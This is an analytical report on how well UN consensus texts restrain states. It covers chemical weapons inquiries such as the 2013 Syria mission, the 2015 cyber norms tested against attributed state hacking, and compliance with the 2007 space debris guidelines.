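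On 30 November 1987 the Assembly adopted a new resolution on the subject without a vote. By then the Soviet Union had begun to accept on-site inspection in other arms talks. In the resolution, the Assembly again asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any member state, and to prepare guidelines and lists of experts and laboratories. It endorsed the guidelines in 1990. Governments therefore agreed to both arrangements by consensus within about 14 months, and the arrangements differ because governments asked for different things.

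Investigations had started before that consensus. In March 1984 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, acting largely on his own authority, sent four specialists to Iran, who confirmed the use of mustard gas and a nerve agent there. Further missions followed until 1988, and from 1986 they named Iraq as responsible. Iraq's use of gas still grew worse. The great powers did not want Iran to win the war, and the Security Council imposed no penalty.

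Since the Assembly endorsed the guidelines, the Secretary-General has used the power three times. Experts who went to Mozambique in 1992 could not confirm a chemical attack, and those who went to Azerbaijan that year found no evidence of one. The third use came more than 20 years later.

The third case was Syria. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked for an inquiry into an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. France and Britain then asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to investigate other attacks, which they suspected the government had carried out. Syria was not a party to the treaty banning chemical weapons, so the treaty's inspectors could not demand entry. Ban appointed a team under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, with experts from the treaty's inspectorate and the World Health Organization. Syria wanted to limit the team to Khan al-Assal, and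 it argued with the UN about access for months.

The team finally reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of the city. The inspectors reached the area within a week, while evidence was still fresh, and took samples from the ground and from survivors. Their report of 16 September described "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. Their mandate did not let them say who was responsible, but they published the angles at which some rockets had struck, and outside analysts used these to argue that government forces had fired the rockets.

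Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons soon afterwards, mainly because the United States had threatened air strikes and Russia had proposed disarmament as a way to avoid them. The two countries agreed on a plan on 14 September, two days before the inquiry's report appeared. The report made the use of sarin very hard to deny, which helped the Security Council to endorse the plan unanimously on 27 September. By mid-2014 ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of the country. However, Syria had hidden part of its programme, and the treaty's inspectorate later found it responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine.

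It is hard to say how much of this depended on the 1987 resolution. Ban could perhaps have sent a team without it, as Pérez de Cuéllar had done. But Ban cited the resolution as the basis for the mission, and Syria probably would not have asked for an inquiry if no recognised procedure had existed. The guidelines also set out how to take samples that laboratories elsewhere could test and governments would find credible. This preparation had cost very little during the two decades when nobody used it.

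Officials in more than a hundred capitals spend weeks on the yearly returns, and no return is known to have exposed a weapons programme that other governments had not already discovered. In the returns, the government under suspicion supplies the evidence. Under the Secretary-General's procedure, an accuser can start an investigation and outsiders collect the evidence, so a dishonest government can obstruct the investigation but cannot write its findings.

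The procedure also has an easier task than finding a secret programme, which may leave no sign outside the laboratory. A sarin attack leaves craters, bodies and chemical traces. Sellström's team could not have found Biopreparat, and the procedure does not cover weapons development in any case. It has never investigated a biological attack, as all its missions since 1984 have concerned chemicals. A deliberate outbreak may look natural for weeks, and by then much of the evidence could be gone.

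## Whether norms restrain conduct that governments value

Government hackers can be as hard to identify as the source of a suspicious outbreak. For cyber operations, though, governments have agreed to more than reports and inquiries. Under voluntary norms that a UN expert group wrote in 2015, they should also refrain from some operations that their own armed forces and intelligence services find useful. That makes the cyber norms a harder test of consensus texts than the space principles of the 1960s, which required the two superpowers to give up very little.

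### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Six groups of government experts worked on state hacking between 2004 and 2021. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) traces the norms to the second group, which noted in 2010 that states lacked a shared understanding of the subject. The third group agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 the fourth group, which included experts from the United States, Russia and China, wrote eleven norms. The General Assembly welcomed its report without a vote on 23 December that year.

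Earlier groups had agreed that international law applied to cyberspace, but the fifth group failed in June 2017 because its experts could not agree on what the law allowed. Western experts wanted to confirm that states may defend themselves against cyberattacks and that the law of armed conflict limits what they do. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Western accounts also blamed Russia and China.

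In 2018 the Assembly voted to create a working group open to every state, which Russia had proposed, and a sixth expert group, which the United States wanted. In 2021 both groups adopted consensus reports that reaffirmed the norms. A second open working group then met until July 2025.

According to Kastelic, no government is on record as explicitly opposing the norms, but delegations argued for years about what to do with them. Most wanted to carry out the existing eleven. Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others considered voluntary norms inadequate and wanted new rules, preferably binding ones. The chair's checklist of practical steps had wide support, but RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* explains that delegations dropped it from the final report as part of a compromise over language on new norms.

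The working group agreed to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. At its opening meeting in March 2026, the new body elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair by acclamation. The UN's disarmament office had circulated her name beforehand, asked for objections by a deadline, and received none. Russia let the election proceed but complained that no resolution authorised this "silence procedure", according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

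States continued to argue over new rules at the first full session in July. Algeria's delegate said that states that had agreed on eleven voluntary norms should be able to agree on binding ones. The American delegate said the United States would not support any language suggesting that new obligations were needed, according to a United Nations transcript. Two working-level groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping states protect it, are due to start work in December 2026. None of the norms has yet become part of a general treaty on state conduct.

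### What the norms ask for

The norms carry letters from (a) to (k). Most ask governments to do something, and three ask them to refrain.

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make the use of information technology more secure |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| (d) | Help one another to prosecute terrorist and criminal uses |
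| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Respond to requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is under attack |
| (i) | Protect supply chains and limit the spread of malicious tools |
| (j) | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly |

| Norm | What states should refrain from |
|---|---|
| (c) | Knowingly letting others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts |
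| (f) | Intentionally damaging critical infrastructure, or impairing its services to the public, in breach of international law |
| (k) | Harming another state's computer emergency response team, or using their own team to attack others |

Armed forces are most likely to find norm (f), on damage to critical infrastructure, inconvenient, but its wording leaves them a lot of room. It covers only operations that also break a state's existing legal obligations. In the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), governments reaffirmed that the norms do not seek to prohibit anything international law permits. They also kept the right to decide which of their own infrastructure is critical, so there is no common list of forbidden targets. Ordinary spying falls outside the norm because it does not damage anything.

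As written, norm (f) has little depth because it requires nothing new of a government that already obeys international law. It might still have an effect if it made unlawful attacks more embarrassing or helped governments agree on which attacks are unlawful.

### Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya

On the day the Assembly welcomed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. They took over computers at three distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later the same hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using software built to operate grid equipment.

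Ukraine blamed Russia, whose expert had helped write the norms that summer. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over both attacks. The charges rested on American criminal law, not on any UN text. Russia denies responsibility.

The same indictment covers NotPetya, a destructive program that the hackers released on 27 June 2017, four days after the fifth expert group broke up. They hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals. It also spread abroad, where it crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

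In February 2018, Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack, and several allies joined them. The White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate, and Britain accused Russia of violating Ukrainian sovereignty. Neither statement mentioned the UN norms, although the attack was a very clear example of the conduct covered by norms (f) on critical infrastructure and (i) on supply chains.

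Governments and the European Union later began to cite the norms when accusing other states of cyberattacks. After Russia disabled the Viasat satellite network an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union called this contrary to what all UN members, including Russia, expected of one another. That September, the White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm on critical infrastructure after an attack shut down government services in Albania. Albania had just broken off diplomatic relations with Iran over the attack. Within days, hackers attacked Albania's border control system, and the Albanian government again blamed Iran. In July 2026, Albania's delegate told the Global Mechanism that the country still faced persistent attacks on its critical infrastructure.

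### State operations since 2024

The following are among the main cases that governments have publicly attributed since the start of 2024. They range from spying to physical damage.

| Operation | Who attributed it, and to whom | Did the accusers invoke the UN norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks | The United States and four allies, to China, February 2024 | No, they issued a technical advisory |
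| Hacking of French public bodies and companies since 2021, and of a television network in 2015 | France, to Russia, April 2025 | Yes |
| Spying on a foreign ministry network that Czechia classes as critical infrastructure | Czechia, to China, May 2025 | Yes |
| Opening of a valve at a Norwegian dam for four hours, April 2025 | Norway's security service, to pro-Russian hackers, August 2025 | No, it warned of Russian efforts to spread fear |
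| Damage at a Danish waterworks, 2024 | Danish military intelligence, to a group tied to Russia, December 2025 | No, it described hybrid warfare |
| Attack on about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant, December 2025 | Polish officials, to Russian services | Not in the response team's technical report |

The two governments that invoked the norms were mainly complaining about spying, which norm (f) does not cover, though France's list included the sabotage of a broadcaster. The three cases closest to the norm's wording were reported by intelligence services and technicians, who have little reason to quote UN texts. The Polish attack cut off nobody's heat or electricity, but it could have affected nearly half a million people in winter.

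China's access to American networks is the most important case for judging restraint. The hackers, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had been inside some networks for at least five years and took little of the information a spy would want. American agencies concluded that the hackers were pre-positioning, or gaining access so they could cause damage later, perhaps during a war over Taiwan. China denied it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting it at a private meeting in Geneva, where they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

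According to RUSI, when the American delegate condemned the practice at the UN in February 2025, China asked the United States to promise that it had never done the same anywhere in the world. The *New York Times* had reported in 2019 that American forces had placed code inside Russia's power grid. Norm (f) does not clearly forbid either country's conduct, because a government can have access to another's power grid for years without damaging anything.

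As far as anyone has shown, China has not used this access to turn anything off. Defenders of the norms could count that as restraint, but fear of American retaliation would explain it at least as well. So would a plan to save the access for a war, since using it sooner would reveal it.

The United States may itself have used a cyberattack against a power grid. In January 2026 its forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a blackout across much of the city. President Trump attributed the blackout to American expertise, and the top US general listed Cyber Command among the units that had taken part. It is unclear how much of the blackout was caused by hacking. If any of it was, whether the operation breached norm (f) depends on whether the raid was lawful, so the norm adds nothing to the argument over the raid's legality.

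Governments may have complied better with norm (k), on emergency response teams. But a foreign military gains little from attacking the people who clean up after incidents, so compliance with this norm would be little evidence of whether governments follow norms that prohibit something they want to do.

### Laws and institutions under the positive norms

Governments have done much more to carry out norms that involve building something. By the International Telecommunication Union's count, 132 countries had a national cyber security strategy in 2024, up from 107 in 2021, and 139 had an active emergency response team. Tonga, for example, set up its team by cabinet decision in 2016.

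The most detailed study of such measures, Pawlak's *A UN Effect* (2026), published by the European think tank Interface, lists EU laws, policies and institutions that serve the aims of each norm. Pawlak finds 55 such activities, plus projects to help other countries. The activities are strongest on critical infrastructure. For instance, the EU's NIS2 law requires organisations in 18 sectors to report significant incidents and every member state to have a response team.

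Pawlak concludes that the EU has put positive commitments into practice more readily than prohibitions. Measures also look most robust where a law defines duties and empowers someone to check that they are met, which fits the view that texts need an enforcer.

The study measures compliance with the norms, not their effect, and Pawlak notes that EU documents seldom frame these measures as contributions to the UN framework. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU law requiring national response teams in February 2013, before the 2015 norms existed, although the law was not adopted until 2016. Pawlak uses the term "alignment" for cases like this, in which states project what they already do at home onto the international text. Governments would probably have built most of these defences anyway, because ransomware gangs were shutting down their hospitals.

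The gap between the two kinds of norm may also be partly because Pawlak studied EU measures and left out national ones. Member states, not EU institutions, control the hackers in their armed forces and intelligence services. The EU can order a power company to report an incident, but it has no cyber command to restrain. Prohibitions are also harder to observe, as Pawlak points out.

Reporting on the norms has the same bias. Australia, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Russia have published papers that connect their domestic measures to particular norms. Russia's paper reviews how its national legislation complies with them. That review may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the norms restrain Russian military intelligence, which carried out the attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

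UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, runs a survey in which states can record how they carry out the norms, but few have made their answers public. Only Czechia had done so when Pawlak's study appeared in mid-July 2026. A week later, Canada told the Global Mechanism that it had recently published its answers too.

More governments have been willing to explain how they think international law applies in cyberspace, and 37 states had published positions by October 2026 (Khotcholava 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). Nemanja Malisevic of Microsoft considers this the working group's most substantive contribution, but says in Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy* that the group produced few tangible outcomes that improved security. Malisevic blames the consensus rule for letting a small number of states block progress.

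### A directory for emergencies

The clearest new institution to come out of the talks is a directory of emergency contacts. If malicious traffic seems to come from a foreign country, an official can look up a diplomat or technician there and ask about it before anyone assumes hostile intent. The 2015 expert group recommended such a directory, but governments did not agree to create it until 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024. By then 92 states, slightly under half of the UN's members, had named a contact, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026).

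Participation in the directory has grown since, and South Africa's delegate spoke of increasing numbers in July 2026, when Kiribati and Tonga were still completing or updating their entries. Large powers that disagree on almost everything else in these talks accept the directory, partly because it is voluntary and does not oblige anyone to respond.

Most of the known activity in the directory is practice. In June 2024 the UN's disarmament office sent the first "ping" test, an email that asks each contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The office organised the first simulated incident in March 2025, and Canada expected another in the autumn of 2026. Argentina's delegate told the Global Mechanism that successful pings were not enough and that states also had to trust the directory enough to use it in a real incident. South Africa's delegate invited governments to share success stories.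 In the statements available for this report from the two days of debate on confidence-building, no speaker described a case in which a call through the directory calmed a crisis.

In Tonga's own example, it relied on partners it already knew when hackers attacked its health system in 2025, and later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly blaming the attackers, according to a United Nations transcript. Small states without such partners have the most to gain from the directory but the fewest people to answer requests. Pacific governments asked others to use the directory proportionately and in good faith, and Australia warned against overwhelming the contacts with requests, but nobody named a country that had misused it.

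The directory can prevent misunderstandings, but it has little bearing on deliberate attacks, where there is no misunderstanding to clear up. As Britain's delegate explained, a victim may use the directory if that would help, but may also decide that there is no point when another state is clearly behind the operation.

### The American and Chinese pledge of 2015

The best-documented case of possible restraint involves a promise between the United States and China. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither country would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Spying for national security remained acceptable. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed a similar rule that November.

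FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted about 60 active intrusions a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the steep decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

Several other things could explain the decline. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have discouraged officers from hacking companies for private profit. Some of the decline may not have been real, because more skilled hackers are harder to detect. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within weeks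 of the pledge.

The pledge probably still contributed something, because it gave Xi a way to avoid sanctions just before a state visit and made a distinction between two kinds of spying, which China had not previously accepted. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the sanctions threat that produced it, much as with Japan's decision to stop driftnet fishing.

The restraint did not last. By November 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two people with stealing business secrets for China's civilian intelligence service, which had taken over much of this work from the military. Relations had meanwhile soured over trade, and the United States had already imposed tariffs, so it had less to offer for good behaviour. Britain and Australia joined the accusation and cited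 China's earlier promises, so the pledge was still useful as a basis for complaint even though it no longer restrained China, if it ever had.

### What blame is worth

The defenders' case centres on that second use. RUSI's contributors describe the UN framework as a common language in which states can express expectations, and governments agreed in the working group's final report that norms allow them to assess one another's activities. A victim who cites a norm can point out that the accused government accepted it too. Hesitant countries may then find it easier to join the accusation, since they can defend an agreed rule without taking sides in a quarrel between great powers.

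Sceptics can reply that states have accused and punished attackers without relying on the norms. In December 2014, the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, and it imposed sanctions two weeks later, before the eleven norms existed. Several countries joined the accusation over NotPetya without mentioning the norms. Russia has also continued to attack infrastructure after being publicly blamed several times. Katherine Getao, a former Kenyan member of the expert groups, wrote in Digital Watch's collection that it remains to be seen whether the talks have tempered any conflict.

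The record supports those who doubt that the norms restrain conduct governments value. The norms did not stop Russia from attacking civilian infrastructure when it saw a military advantage, and no public evidence shows another government giving up an operation because of them. Defenders have a reasonable case that the norms have changed the language of accusations, since accusers cite them more often than they did in 2018, but nobody has shown that citing them makes an accusation do more harm to the accused.

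A rise in attacks would not show whether the norms restrain governments, because hacking of every kind has grown. A better test would compare targets that the norms protect with similar targets that they don't. Suppose that in the six years before 2015 governments made 10 destructive attacks on power, water and hospital systems and 20 on other targets, such as broadcasters, and that in the next six years they made 20 and 60. Attacks on protected targets doubled while attacks on the others tripled. If both had tripled, there would have been 30 attacks on protected targets, so the norms might have prevented 10. Researchers would have to count failed attempts as well as successful attacks, because otherwise they could mistake better defences for restraint.

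Testing the claim about blame would require different data. For each attributed operation, researchers could record whether the accusers cited a norm, how many countries joined them, what penalties followed and how soon the attacker struck again. They would have to compare operations of similar severity, because governments may cite norms only in the cases they care about most.

The best evidence of restraint would be internal records, and an earlier case suggests what they might contain. The *New York Times* reported in 2009 that American planners had prepared in 2003 to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by hacking, but officials refused permission because they feared the damage would spread through the world's financial system. The refusal came twelve years before there was a norm to obey, so a norm cannot explain it.

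## Whether voluntary guidelines change what satellite operators do

Radar shows whether a dead satellite is still in orbit, so outsiders can check an operator's conduct without seeing its internal records. This makes it unusually easy to compare what operators do with the UN guidelines on space debris, which the General Assembly endorsed in December 2007. Following the guidelines also requires some sacrifice, because operators have to spend fuel and money on satellites that no longer earn anything.

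### Why dead satellites are dangerous

Space debris consists of human-made objects in orbit that no longer serve a purpose, from spent rocket stages to flecks of paint. In low Earth orbit, up to 2,000 kilometres above the surface, objects travel at 25,000 kilometres an hour or more, so a piece one centimetre across can wreck a satellite. The European Space Agency's overview for 2024 (ESA, 2025) estimates that more than 1.2 million pieces are at least that big. Tracking networks follow only about 40,000 objects. The number of working satellites has passed 14,000, according to IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium Main Points* (2026).

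Debris can also produce more debris. In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler and a colleague warned that fragments from one collision could cause others, in a chain reaction. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one and left about 2,000 trackable pieces. The European Space Agency's latest full report, ESA (2026), projects that debris in low orbit would keep growing even if all launches stopped.

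An abandoned satellite at 400 or 500 kilometres usually falls within a few years because thin air slows it, while one at 800 kilometres can stay up for a century or more. An operator that abandons a satellite at the higher altitude saves the fuel it would need to bring it down, and everyone else who uses the orbit shares the collision risk.

### From engineers' rules to a UN text

In 2001 the US government adopted common practices based on a debris standard that NASA wrote in 1995. By then NASA and the European, Japanese and Russian space agencies had founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), a technical forum that now has 13 members. The IADC published its own guidelines in 2002. The American entry in UNOOSA's *Compendium of Space Debris Mitigation Standards Adopted by States and International Organizations* (2025) describes the 2001 practices as a primary source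 for both the IADC guidelines and the later UN guidelines.

The UN space committee, COPUOS, then prepared a version for all states. Its *Revised draft space debris mitigation guidelines* (2006) records that a working group approved a consensus text on 28 February 2006. According to a United Nations account of the process, governments circulated the text at home to make sure they could consent to it. The committee endorsed it in 2007.

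COPUOS left the numbers out of its *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines*. The agencies already had technical rules, but the committee saw a benefit in "high-level qualitative guidelines, having wider acceptance". The right-hand column below gives stricter or more exact rules from other texts.

| Subject | UN guidelines of 2007 | A more exact rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Objects released in normal use | Design spacecraft not to release any, or minimise the effect | France: fragments from explosive devices must be under 1 mm |
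| Accidental break-ups | Design against them, and drain fuel and batteries after the mission | France: probability below 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidental collisions | Estimate and limit the probability | ESA's own projects: below 1 in 1,000 between retirement and re-entry |
| Deliberate destruction | Avoid it if the debris would last; if "necessary", do it at low altitude | France: banned for parts of rockets |
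| Low orbit after a mission | Remove the object, or avoid its "long-term presence" | Space agencies: 25 years at most |
| Geostationary orbit after a mission | Leave the object where it will not interfere | Space agencies: a formula for the minimum height |

The formula in the last row shows how much detail the UN text omits. Geostationary satellites circle about 35,800 kilometres up and appear to stand still over one point on the equator. Under the agencies' rules, a retired one should move to a nearly circular orbit that is higher by at least

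ΔH = 235 + 1,000 × C × A/m kilometres,

where C measures how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite, A is its cross-section in square metres and m is its mass in kilograms without fuel. With C at 1.5 and A/m at 0.02, the minimum is 265 kilometres. An engineer can plan a fuel reserve from that figure, but not from advice to avoid interference.

### Which countries made the rules binding

The General Assembly invited states to carry out the guidelines through their own national mechanisms. The compendium, which relies on voluntary government submissions, has entries from 46 countries. Seventeen countries describe debris rules that bind operators in general. Four others (Azerbaijan, Germany, India and Italy) describe partial arrangements, such as contract terms for projects that the national space agency funds. The remaining 25 countries, including Czechia, one of the three governments that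 started the compendium, have no binding rules.

These numbers are only a rough guide. China, which has its own debris rules, has no entry, and some entries are old. Brazil reported in 2022 that it had no national guidelines, but ITU's *Guidelines, Codes of Conduct and Best Practices* now lists a Brazilian space law. Some countries without rules also have little to regulate. Cuba, for example, pointed out that it owns no spacecraft and so creates no debris.

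Some terms in national space laws appear to come from the space agencies' guidelines rather than the UN's. Eleven of the 17 countries passed their main space law after 2007, which seems to support the view that voluntary texts become law, but seven of the 17 entries mention a 25-year limit for leaving low orbit that does not appear in the UN guidelines. Austria's explanatory report says that the "internationally recognised guidelines" in its law are first and foremost those of the agencies. Liechtenstein's government wrote that the UN version was somewhat less precise.

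Other countries give the UN text a larger role. Australia requires a debris plan based on a recognised international standard, and accepts either the UN guidelines or the agencies' rules. Belgium would apply the UN guidelines first and supplement them with the agencies' rules, but it had not yet applied its law when it wrote its entry. British assessors hold applicants to both, using general clauses about contamination and interference in a 1986 act.

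Legally binding rules are not always precise. ESPI's *Space Debris Mitigation* (2024), from a European space policy think tank, finds that many international and national instruments contain principles but few concrete requirements.

### France and the United States

France passed a space operations act in 2008 and issued detailed technical rules under it in 2011. An operator needs government authorisation, and the French space agency first checks the design. Under the 2011 rules, a satellite that passes through low orbit had to come down in a controlled re-entry. If the operator could prove this was impossible, the satellite had to leave low orbit within 25 years. The operator also had to show at least a 90 percent probability of having enough energy left for the final manoeuvres.

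The French regulation's order of preference matches the UN text, which also puts controlled removal first. But its time limit matches the agencies' rules, and its 90 percent requirement has no counterpart in the UN guidelines. Djibouti's 2023 decree repeated much of the French regulation, including the one-millimetre limit on fragments and the 90 percent figure. Djibouti probably took these details from French law rather than from anything the General Assembly endorsed.

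In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has leverage over satellite operators because satellites need radio frequencies. It has required debris plans from commercial applicants since 2004. In September 2022 it ordered satellites in low Earth orbit to leave within five years of the end of their missions, instead of 25. According to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*, the rule has applied since September 2024.

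The commission can also influence foreign companies through access to the American market, the same leverage used in the driftnet case. An operator that wants to serve American customers through a satellite licensed abroad must explain its debris plans or show that its own government regulates it directly and effectively.

In October 2023 the FCC announced its first penalty over space debris. The television company DISH had promised to raise an old geostationary satellite by 300 kilometres, but it ran short of fuel and raised it only about 122. DISH agreed to pay $150,000. That is very little for a company of its size, but the commission could also refuse or delay DISH's next licence.

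The five-year rule is stricter than both the UN guidelines and the agencies' 25-year maximum. ESA adopted the same limit for its own projects in 2023. The UN wording is vague enough that a regulator can shorten the permitted time without contradicting it. But a stricter deadline helps only if operators meet it, and a 2023 article on the website of Kratos, a satellite technology company, asked what a five-year limit would achieve when so many satellites were still not meeting the 25-year one.

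### Who clears low orbit

ESA judges compliance from tracking data. It treats a satellite as retired once a full calendar year has passed without a manoeuvre, and then calculates how long the satellite will stay in orbit. For satellites without engines, it estimates the retirement date from similar missions. The results can therefore change from one edition to the next. Its current figures cover satellites that retired by the end of 2024 and rocket stages up to 2025.

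The agency's reports show clear improvement over a short time. The 2023 figures below come from the Kratos article. The first two rows give the lowest and highest yearly results by mass in the preceding decade.

| | 2023 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites retired in orbits that meet the 25-year limit | 40–70% | 40–90% |
| Rocket stages left in orbits that meet the 25-year limit | 60–85% | 60–90% |
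| Controlled re-entry of rocket stages after launch, latest level | over 40% | over 65% |

Rocket stages are the better evidence of deliberate effort, because a controlled re-entry takes fuel and planning. A decade ago, only about 10 percent of stages re-entered under control. According to ESA's overview for 2024, about 90 percent of stages in low orbit, by number, now meet the 25-year limit, and about 80 percent would meet a five-year limit.

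The overall compliance rate for satellites includes both operators that acted to comply and those that complied by luck or because they had chosen a low orbit for other reasons. A small satellite released at 450 kilometres complies even if its owner does nothing. ESA separates these cases, and the table below groups its figures for satellites retired since 2020. The last column shows the share still expected to be in low orbit after 25 years.

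| Mass | Orbit already met the limit; no action | Orbit already met the limit; operator acted anyway | Operator lowered a higher orbit or steered the satellite down | Failed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 10–100 kg | 86.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 40.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 37% | 4% | 15% | 43% |

Large constellations dominate the third row. ESA defines a constellation as a system of at least 20 satellites that work together, and SpaceX's Starlink is by far the largest. Its satellites fly low enough to meet the 25-year limit without any action, as the Kratos article notes. About half of the satellites in this weight class made a disposal manoeuvre that the limit did not require.

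Operators did much worse with satellites that started too high. In the 100–1,000 kilogram class, about 9 percent needed to be steered down, and operators succeeded with at most one in nine of those. For satellites over a tonne, the success rate was at most a quarter. These are upper limits because some of the satellites that operators steered down may already have been in short-lived orbits.

Large satellites do not show a clear improvement either. In ESA's figures for periods beginning in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020, the share that meets the 25-year limit stays between 57 and 62 percent. Deliberate action by operators rose from 9 percent in the first period to 19 percent in the last, but fewer large satellites were in orbits that would decay on their own, which offset the increase.

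Among satellites that had to act, the yearly success rate over the past decade ranged from 5 to 85 percent and trended upward. Even the earliest of those years came about eight years after the Assembly endorsed the guidelines. In its projections, ESA assumes a success rate of only 15 percent for satellites outside constellations, based on its observations since 2017. For constellations, it generally assumes 90 percent where it has no better information.

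Some natural decay is planned, though. Austria requires operators of satellites without engines to choose an orbit that decays within 25 years, so a satellite's natural decay can be the result of a rule. SpaceX planned to fly its first Starlink satellites at about 1,150 kilometres, but in 2018 it asked the FCC for permission to use 550 instead. It cited faster removal of dead satellites, but a lower orbit also shortens the delay on an internet connection, and a company with thousands of satellites at one altitude has its own reasons to keep that altitude clear of debris.

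The Kratos article reports that commercial operators are better than military ones at clearing their satellites from low orbit, and that constellations do better than single satellites. Commercial operators may do better because licences mostly bind companies. The FCC's rules do not cover the US government's own stations, and Finland exempts its armed forces from needing authorisation. But military satellites may also be older or heavier, so the difference does not prove that licensing works.

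Geostationary orbit has no air to drag satellites down, so every successful disposal there is deliberate. Over the past decade, operators tried to comply for 85 to 100 percent of the satellites they retired there, and succeeded for 70 to 90 percent in most years. That is much better than in low orbit, which the same UN text covers. The obvious difference is self-interest, because operators hold assigned positions in a single crowded ring, and a company that leaves a dead satellite there endangers its own replacement.

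It is hard to tell from tracking data whether operators follow the guidelines on break-ups, because nobody on the ground can see whether an operator has drained a fuel tank. Accidental break-ups have not become less frequent, averaging 9.8 a year over the past two decades against 9.3 over the whole space age. With far more objects in orbit, the risk for each one has probably fallen, but in 2024 alone break-ups added more than 3,000 tracked fragments, most of them from propulsion failures.

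ESA notes that the amount of debris in orbit would not fall even if operators complied better with the old rules and met the common goal of 90 percent successful disposal. If launches and disposal continue as they are, ESA expects the long-term risk in low orbit to reach four times the level it considers an acceptable first target.

### Weapon tests after 2007

The UN guidelines have had less visible influence on armed forces than on other satellite operators. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 trackable fragments, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. A month later, China was among the states that let the draft guidelines pass by consensus. Three other countries have destroyed satellites since the Assembly endorsed the guidelines.

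| Date | State | Approximate altitude | Tracked fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | United States | 250 km | Fewer than 200 |
| March 2019 | India | 280 km | More than 100 |
| November 2021 | Russia | 480 km | More than 1,500 |

The United States shot down one of its own spy satellites in February 2008, two months after the UN General Assembly endorsed the debris guidelines. It said the failed satellite was about to fall to Earth with a tank of toxic fuel, though some critics suspected a weapon test. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapon test, and the debris forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their spacecraft.

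The guideline on deliberate destruction can be read as allowing all of this. States are supposed to avoid creating "long-lived debris" and, when a break-up is "necessary", to carry it out low enough for the fragments to fall soon. The American and Indian cases arguably complied. Russia's is harder to defend, although re-entries of its debris had already peaked in 2022.

No state has since destroyed a satellite at as high an altitude as China did in 2007. The guideline may have contributed slightly to this, but every state capable of such a test also has satellites to protect, and China's test drew strong foreign criticism. States that wanted a firmer commitment later sought a vote in the UN General Assembly.

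### The sustainability guidelines of 2019

In 2010, COPUOS also began negotiating a broader set of guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. Delegations had agreed on 12 guidelines by 2016 and nine more by early 2018, but the working group's mandate ran out before it could settle the rest or adopt a final report. The committee adopted the 21 agreed guidelines in June 2019.

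The guidelines cover national regulation, the safety of operations, international cooperation and research. For example, states should share contact details and orbital data so that operators can avoid collisions. States did not reach consensus on seven drafts, including rules for actively removing or intentionally destroying objects in space. In its 2021 compendium entry, Spain still wanted the UN to discuss criteria for both in depth. The need for consensus thus postponed the subjects on which states most distrust one another, since a spacecraft that can remove a dead satellite could also remove a working one.

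The UN space office published a British-funded study in 2022, based on interviews about how governments and others were using the guidelines. Like the interviews on the biological weapons returns, it cannot show whether anyone acted differently.

Governments' own reports have the same weakness. Canada says it regularly assesses how far it has carried out the 21 guidelines, and Chile says it operates its satellite in line with them. ESA has published its yearly debris report since 2017, two years before the committee adopted the guidelines, though it says it writes the report in response to them. This is another case of what Pawlak, writing about cyber norms, called alignment.

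### What the UN text added

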